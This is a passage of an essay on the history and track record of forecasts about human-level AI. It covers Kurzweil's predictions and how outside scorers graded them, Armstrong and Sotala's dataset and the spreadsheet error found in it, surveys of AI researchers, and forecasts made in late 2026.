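De Garis was right that people would become alarmed before machines surpassed them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Many signatories would object to being called Terrans, since the statement leaves open whether such machines could be built later.

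Hardly anyone in politics argues for the Cosmist side as de Garis described it. AI companies and their supporters usually promise cures, economic growth and an advantage over China, not successors to humanity. The industry is also divided over regulation. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has opposed state regulation of AI, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. Both sides work with politicians from both main American parties, so no Cosmist or Terran party has formed. There have been threats, including one that led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in November 2025, but nothing resembling a war.

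Many voters are more concerned about AI's effects on their neighbourhoods. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. This is much closer to the local resistance Brown and Duguid described than to a struggle over which species should rule.

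AI companies have also taken up a weaker form of Joy's proposal to limit dangerous knowledge. After their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the two companies announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings, but not that they would pause the research. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. So far this is only a proposal, and Vinge would have expected competition to defeat such an agreement.

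Kaczynski's forecast of a tiny elite has partly come true, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But ordinary people use AI too, and anyone with suitable hardware can run models that developers have released. Employers also still need most workers. The Cyborg camp is the smallest, since people with brain implants wanted to move or speak again, not to become artilects.

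## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions and their scores

Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation in a hotel bar had alarmed Bill Joy, put dates on far more forecasts than Vinge or de Garis did. He had built a machine that read print aloud to blind people, and he began studying trends because he thought many technology companies failed by launching products at the wrong time. His 1999 book contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019, enough for others to score.

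### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he modelled it with two quantities, the power of computers (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build them (W). He assumed that computer power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power (dW/dt = bV). Together these give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.

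He then added that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, so the doublings come closer together over time. If computing power doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in 20 years. If it started at that rate but the rate rose by 5% a year, it would double about 17 times instead of 10 and grow almost 150,000-fold.

The equations do not show that any of this will happen, because the assumption that V = aW already rules out diminishing returns. Critics of Good's intelligence explosion dispute that diminishing returns can be ruled out. Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of calculating machines since 1900, from which he took his dates.

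### How he reached 2029 and 2045

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. By 2005 he was using a figure of 10¹⁶. According to a Fourmilab review of his 2005 book, he expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 in about 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test in about 2030. He expected engineers to use the years in between to develop the software by working out how the brain does its job.

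Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020, but in 2025 a $2,000 graphics card did only about 10¹⁴ ordinary calculations a second. He also expected engineers to copy the brain, and they trained language models on text instead. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, he will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the reasons.

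Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, when he expected the computers built in a single year to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. He assumed ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations a second, for a total of 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, so if the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would get a billion times as much. The threshold of a billion is arbitrary. If he had chosen a million, the same growth would have given a date of about 2037.

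For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second in 2045, up from 10¹⁶ in 2020, computing power per dollar would have to double 33 times, or once every nine months. Kurzweil now says it has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, a figure quoted in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. That is 56 doublings, or one about every 18 months. At that pace, it would reach the 2045 level in about 2070, even if the hardware of 2020 had been on schedule. The 2045 date therefore depends on much faster growth, but growth slowed in the 2010s.

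### The dates from book to book

| Book | Human-level AI | People and machines |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) | A computer passes the Turing test between 2020 and 2070 | – |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2029 | No clear distinction between people and computers by 2099 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 2029 | Tiny robots ("nanobots") in the brain in the 2030s, singularity in 2045 |
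| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | 2029 | Nanobots link the brain to remote computers in the 2030s, singularity in 2045 |

Kurzweil has hardly moved his main dates since 1999, although an older Fortune profile gives 2027 for machines that surpass people. His predictions of how much intelligence will increase have varied more. In 2005 he wrote of a billionfold increase, but a 2024 interview covered in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* gives a millionfold. In September 2026 he still stood by 2029 and 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

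Kurzweil told Science Friday that about a thousand people came to a conference at Stanford to discuss his 2029 date for human-level AI, that their average estimate was a hundred years, and that nobody expected it within thirty. These figures are his recollection, not a published poll. The date was bold but not unheard of, since Vinge's predicted range ended in 2030.

No nanobot of the kind he described exists. In September 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a Californian company that wants to connect brains to computers with nanoparticles inhaled through the nose (Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026)). Such particles would be far simpler than robots. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he defended merging with AI, saying that expanding human thinking is "the definition of humans".

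He has also predicted "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. At present it adds a few months. His 2024 book put this point at around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people", and he now gives 2032 (Hopewell 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*). He expects AI to simulate in hours what clinical trials take years to establish. But most of the relevant treatments are still in cell studies, animal trials or early human research (Gefen 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*). Finding out whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives will take a long time unless simulations become good enough to replace most of the waiting.

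### What the scorers found

Early in 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct. Later that year he published a longer analysis, in which he counted 147 predictions in the same book. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning they came true slightly late. Together these make 127, or 86%, a figure he still quotes.

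Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions. His report on the 2009 predictions, *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them as 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false). A separate group from a volunteering site called Youtopia gave harsher ratings. For the 2019 predictions, 34 people rated up to 105 statements each, and 24 of them rated all 105.

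| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | – | 14%, mostly "partially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 66% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong found that just over half of the 3,078 ratings were a flat "false". The volunteers agreed with one another moderately well. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of a statement's ratings is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2 if half answer "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97, and the most disputed statement reached 1.7. The raters were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality.

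The volunteers came largely from an online forum about reasoning and AI, so they were not a random sample, and some may have known little about particular industries. But Kurzweil was judging his own work, and even the most generous outside group gave him about half the score he gave himself. In the original report, Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. That seems fair, because 42% is respectable for specific ten-year predictions, many of which were far from obvious in 1999. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later used the case in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

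### Three predictions and their wording

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 "individuals primarily use portable computers", much lighter and thinner than those of 1999. Laptops overtook desktop computers in worldwide sales in 2008, so this was a hit. His next sentence, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes, added that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings, but hardly anyone wore a computer in an earring. Kurzweil gets one right out of two if a scorer treats the sentences separately, but none if the scorer treats them as a single prediction about personal computing.

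His forecast of "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel in 2009 was clearly wrong because no country had highways that drove people's cars for them. He also wrote that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional", and they were. One volunteer rated the first statement false and the second true, so he again scored one out of two. The second prediction counted as much as the first, although it forecast no change.

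Kurzweil's prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009 is disputed. In 2010 he insisted that "many if not most" chips already used vertical stacking. The science writer John Rennie, who wrote the *IEEE Spectrum* article, called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach only 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil was right if "common" means that a buyer could easily find one, but wrong if it means a large share of all chips. If raters split evenly between 1 and 5 on such a prediction, their average would be 3, the same as if they had all been undecided.

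### Whether the 2019 misses have since come true

Stacked memory chips are now standard in phones and AI processors, so that prediction was at worst some years early. Several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 have also come closer to true since that date. He expected most computing power to go to "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms". By 2026 this is plausible for neural networks, because AI processors supply so much of the world's computing power, but not for genetic algorithms. He also expected people to begin having relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers. Few did in 2019, but a 2025 survey found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

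Other missed predictions are still wrong. Ordinary computers still do not use carbon nanotube circuits, and virtual reality does not give a convincing sense of touch over the whole body. He predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, but it is about 79 in the United States. The pandemic briefly made remote teaching and meetings normal in 2020, but many people went back to classrooms and offices when they could. On the whole, his forecasts about software have come true late, while those about new materials and biology have not come true.

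Armstrong suggested checking the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039 to test two explanations. If Kurzweil is always about ten years too early, most of the list should be true by 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, most of it should be true by 2039. The first explanation would move his main forecast, human-level AI, to 2039, and the second would move it to 2059. Recent progress in AI makes both dates look late, so a correction that fits his virtual reality predictions probably doesn't fit his AI predictions. Later checks also favor Kurzweil because his predictions, once true, usually stay true.

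### The criticisms and his replies

Rennie's main complaint was that loose wording made many of the predictions almost impossible to refute. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant that phones and other small devices would do their work, such devices were already on sale when he said it. Rennie also thought Kurzweil got too much credit for predicting in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to worldwide networks. French households already had nearly three million terminals for looking up phone numbers, buying tickets and exchanging messages.

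When the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions that had apparently failed, Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick seven out of 108. His objection was reasonable, and Armstrong's volunteers met it by scoring the whole list. Kurzweil also argued that he had written about decades rather than single years, so a prediction that came true a year or two late should count. That is reasonable for a trend in society, but he had taken up forecasting because companies fail when their timing is wrong. A business that launched a translating telephone in 2009 because of his book would have been several years too early.

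Other critics attacked the exponential curves. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, examined Kurzweil's claim that the world would soon make as much progress in 14 years as in the twentieth century, then as much again in seven. If those intervals keep halving, progress becomes infinitely fast in 2028. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re* (2000) whether Kurzweil was drawing a line through milestones he had chosen himself. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* similarly criticizes the 2005 book for presenting many rising curves and leaving out technologies that did not follow the pattern. One of those curves, for processor clock speed, flattened around the time the book came out.

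Kurzweil answers that each technology slows down, but another then takes over. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, valves, transistors and chips. He accepts that growth cannot continue for ever, but thinks the physical limits are so distant that they hardly matter. He was right that computing would keep improving after clock speeds stopped rising, though the nanotubes he expected to take over played no part in this.

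### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin accepted in *Singularity draft review* (2005) that computing would keep getting cheaper, and asked how that would affect the rest of the economy. That depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1%, the elasticity is 1 and total spending stays the same. As computing gets cheaper, spending on it rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the second case, computing becomes almost free while the rest of life goes on much as before.

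Small differences in elasticity have large effects on spending. If the price falls a thousandfold in 20 years, spending doubles with an elasticity of 1.1 and halves with 0.9. With 1.5 it rises about 32-fold, and computing starts to take over the economy. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because ordinary steady growth continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. He thought it was slightly above 1 in 2005.

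He also suggested why it might stay there. Each equal improvement in weather forecasting requires multiplying the amount of computation, so even exponentially cheaper computers bring only steady progress. Similarly, each further gain in language models' ability to predict text has usually required many times more computing power. Kurzweil holds that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology", in which case progress in medicine, energy and manufacturing would all speed up too. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he expected so much economic growth that America's debts would look like "a molehill" by 2040. So far, federal debt held by the public has instead risen from about 35% of annual output in 2005 to about 100%.

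Quiggin republished the argument in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, commenting that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. In November he applied it to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He saw two possibilities. Either superintelligent agents would take over the economy, or AI would transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second slightly more plausible but thought nobody could be sure.

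Quiggin's objection is a good reason not to infer an economic explosion from cheap computing alone. It is a weaker objection to the 2029 date, because a machine could match people at intellectual work before it had much effect on growth. He accepts that superintelligent agents would lead to explosive growth, so his conclusion depends on AI staying uneven.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor does (Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*). Kapor argued that people understand the world partly through their bodies and emotions, and that judges would detect a machine without this experience.

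*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets much stricter rules than the experiments that language models have passed. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in each trial. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or exceed that of two of the three people.

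The computer could fail even if the judges could not tell it apart from the other candidates. It would be as likely as anyone else to come in each position, so it would rank high enough only about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not make clear how many the computer has to pass. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, settles such details.

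The bet is still open. Kurzweil did not claim victory when the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, and he expected a long period of doubtful claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In September 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him an 85% chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). Progress since then has probably improved his chances, but someone still has to organise the test, and AI companies have little reason to build a model that can pass as human for two hours.

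### 2029 after 27 years

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI once seemed wildly early but is now close to the middle of expert opinion, and some prominent forecasters expect it sooner. In BBC Science Focus's *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil said that 2029 was "starting to look like a conservative view". In TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he says AI might convince people in 2027 or 2028, but not in 2026, the year Elon Musk had named.

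OpenAI's Sam Altman went further in July 2026, saying that we are already "in the singularity". Researchers disagreed in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), because AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter. Altman's remark also does not mean that Kurzweil's 2045 prediction has come true early, since Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean people merging with machines vastly more powerful than all human brains.

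The 2029 forecast could end in the same kind of argument as the one over three-dimensional chips. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as promising an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". In a 2024 interview that ZME Science reported, he expected AI to match the most skilled people "in most respects" by 2029, but allowed a few more years for Oscar-winning screenplays and deep new philosophical ideas. If AI at the end of 2029 can do nearly all office work and research but cannot write a great film or repair a bathroom, he could reasonably claim to have been right under the second wording, but not the first.

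## What studies of the whole record found

Researchers have to compare many forecasters of machine intelligence to see whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Stuart Armstrong, who organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, did this with Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group.

### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used 257 predictions that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level machine intelligence. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the median expert if a source reported several. If someone gave a date only for a less capable or a superhuman machine, he used that date without correcting it.

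The forecasts disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common, but 34 of the 95 put the machine 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called this cluster weak evidence that forecasters choose dates soon enough to interest people and late enough to avoid embarrassment. But someone who had thought hard about the question could also arrive at twenty years.

Armstrong and Sotala tested another cynical theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. If so, a 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 should predict that AI will arrive in about 40 years, and a 60-year-old in about 20. The theory seems to be wrong. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age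 and predicted waiting time.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts develop good judgement when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody in 2012 could get such feedback about a machine that did not exist. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished insight from "grind", steady work whose pace people can estimate. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age hinted that a proof was not close. The proof came 14 years later, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2012 could have forecast that date.

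### The spreadsheet error

The paper's most striking finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same forecasts, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. The paper's counts of 62 experts and 33 non-experts matched a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority". A journalist who quoted experts could therefore count as an expert, while an AI researcher who gave detailed reasons might not. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

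Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again. The table combines his percentages with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level machine intelligence.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date in forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
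| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six people in the last row since 2000, but they appear to differ. AGI researchers may have known more than the others, or people who already expected AI soon may have been more likely to work on it. The AGI researchers' dates look better in 2026 than they did in 2012, but that does not settle which explanation is right, because a biased group can also be correct.

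Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, but argued that the general conclusion about experts still stood because experts disagreed with one another, many of their past forecasts had failed, and the psychological research had not changed. This defence is fair, but disagreement proves only that most of the experts were wrong, and some may still have had good reasons for their dates.

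### What survived the re-analysis

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by removing duplicates, survey results, predictions that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It added a few missing predictions and ended up with 65.

They also interpreted the statements differently. Under Armstrong's rules, "within about 100 years" could become a date 50 years away, while "in about 100 years" stayed at 100, although the speakers probably meant about the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. This method is also flawed, because someone who says that AI will "obviously" exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. The median date was 2037 by this measure and 2030 by Armstrong's.

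Forecasts from before and after 2000 looked a similar number of years ahead. Forecasters may have been ignoring new evidence, but most of the predictions were made within a period of about twenty years, so there was little time for a change to appear. The six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic, though the computer scientists Michie polled in 1972 were not.

Another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments was flawed. They noticed that 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed had about the same mix of time horizons as all the others, and inferred that newer forecasts probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts objected that short forecasts fail sooner. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, all three sets of 10-year forecasts have failed, but only two sets of 20-year forecasts and one set of 30-year forecasts.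 Half of the failures are then 10-year forecasts, although these made up a third of all forecasts. So if the failed forecasts have the same mix of horizons as the others, people's forecasting habits have probably changed.

### Were the early researchers foolish?

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues closely examined five famous predictions. They concluded that all the forecasters had been overconfident and that explicit models did better than intuition. They also warned against hindsight. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who were among the leading experts of the time, had a careful and detailed plan. They thought a selected group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, wrote that the field's optimism would fade and that computers would have great trouble with ambiguous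 language. Dreyfus was right for decades, although a sensible reader at the time would have trusted the experts. He was also overconfident, since he suggested that digital computers might be near their limits, and they now handle ambiguous language very well.

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser guessed that with more than 40 hours of study in the 1960s he would have ended up closer to the sceptics than to Simon and Minsky. He admitted that he could not set aside what he knew about how the forecasts turned out.

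Some people doubted such forecasts at the time. At a 1961 discussion, Minsky said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might match human intelligence "in fairly broad areas" if it only had more memory. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

Muehlhauser found that extreme optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that even then it was less common than the famous quotations suggest. Simon, for example, forecast in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

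The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as checking computer orders. In 1984 senior researchers were already warning one another that inflated hopes could bring an "AI winter". MIRI's data include only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Most AI researchers of that generation therefore did not promise human-level AI in twenty years, contrary to the common joke that researchers always have.

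### A harsher scorer

A software engineer working alone checked the records of people on Wikipedia's list of futurists and graded much more strictly than Armstrong's volunteers. Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had written too vaguely to be given a percentage. For comparison, the engineer also graded some people remembered as better forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who got 100%.

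In this account, the better forecasters knew their subject in detail and learned from their mistakes. The worse ones applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject and cited their past successes to promote new predictions. This is plausible and agrees with larger studies of forecasting, but the engineer picked the good examples from memory, and nobody else rated the predictions. Caplan's perfect score came mainly from betting against other people's rash claims, and anyone can get a high score by predicting that unlikely things will not happen.

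Kurzweil's scores vary widely with the scorer and the list of predictions. This engineer gave him 7%, Armstrong's two main panels gave him 24% and 42%, and he gave himself 86%. The lists differed, so the scorers' standards explain only part of the gap.

### Why these records mislead

All these studies use statements that somebody remembered or could easily find. Of the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' data, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so AI Impacts' dataset, the best known, held about one in twenty. Muehlhauser suspects that early sceptics also had less reason to publish, since a researcher who thought the question premature would have written about something else.

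Most of the statements also leave out how sure the speaker was. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years". He was saying that nobody knew, which is very hard to record as a date. Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn his statement into a forecast for 2229.

A missed date is also weak evidence about the forecaster's reasoning. Suppose two people predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive by 2000. One expected programmers to write down the rules of thought, while the other expected artificial neural networks to learn from examples once computers were a thousand times faster. Both were wrong about the date, but the second had largely foreseen the method and mainly underestimated how much computing it would need. The second forecast would have been far more useful to anyone planning research.

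### Surveys that asked for odds

Surveys can avoid some of these problems by asking many researchers the same questions and recording their probabilities. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Alexander scored the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The median date had been too early for six milestones and too late for six, which is about what we would expect from well-calibrated forecasters.

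Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, mostly with different people, and their forecasts were poor. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast, some of them before the survey was taken. The researchers surveyed had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

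Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. If nothing relevant had changed between the surveys, careful forecasters would have kept the same dates, while people who always say "ten years" would have given dates six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two, so the 2016 panel may have been partly lucky.

The largest error has become clear since Alexander wrote. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037, but AI systems had done it by 2026. The 2016 forecast that a robot would fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021 was too early. Like most people before them, the researchers misjudged which tasks would be hard for machines.

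Forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every occupation it was 2138, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and got a median of 2047 for the first question, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The researchers' opinions were probably not firm, since their answers changed so much with the wording and from one year to the next.

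Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with only 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. But rapid progress makes bold forecasters look good, and the boldest forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s did very badly.

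### The forecasts of late 2026

Prominent forecasters now give dates only one to three years away, though they are not all forecasting the same thing.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
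| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", able to do the thinking an ordinary person can do | About 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |

Legg has hardly changed position. In a 2011 interview with the blogger, he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports his current estimate. Hassabis has moved his date closer, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He has proposed a demanding standard, the "Einstein Test", which asks whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that his company still has several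 technical limits to overcome.

The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, has published the most detailed reasoning. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become dissatisfied with that method because nobody knows what task length would amount to full automation (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

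They preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and to assume that the gain doubles at regular intervals. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Three doublings would raise it to 4, so they would work five times as fast. The starting figure is the weak point because it depends partly on programmers' own reports.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They admitted that the model had been wrong and shortened their forecasts sharply.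 Most of their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These methods are not independent, since nearly all of them assume that the recent acceleration will continue, and the biggest single influence on the forecasts was METR's estimate for Anthropic.

Good and Moravec could measure the price and speed of computers, but had to guess how those would turn into intelligence. Today's forecasters can measure systems that already do some of the work human-level AI would do, and they find out within months whether a short-term forecast was right. Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012 that forecasters lacked this feedback. It should improve judgement about the next few months more than judgement about the final steps to human-level AI, which nobody has observed.

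Clear sceptics are harder to find than they were a few years ago. In VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Carl Franzen argues that the singularity has not arrived, because people still choose the problems, suggest the first strategies and interpret the results. But he also thinks AI has clearly crossed a threshold. Quiggin is more doubtful, and leans towards the view that AI will transform only a few fields, such as programming and mathematics. His doubt is reasonable, because the best measurements come from those fields, where a computer can check the answer. More evidence may come soon, since several of the forecasts in the table can fail by the end of 2027.
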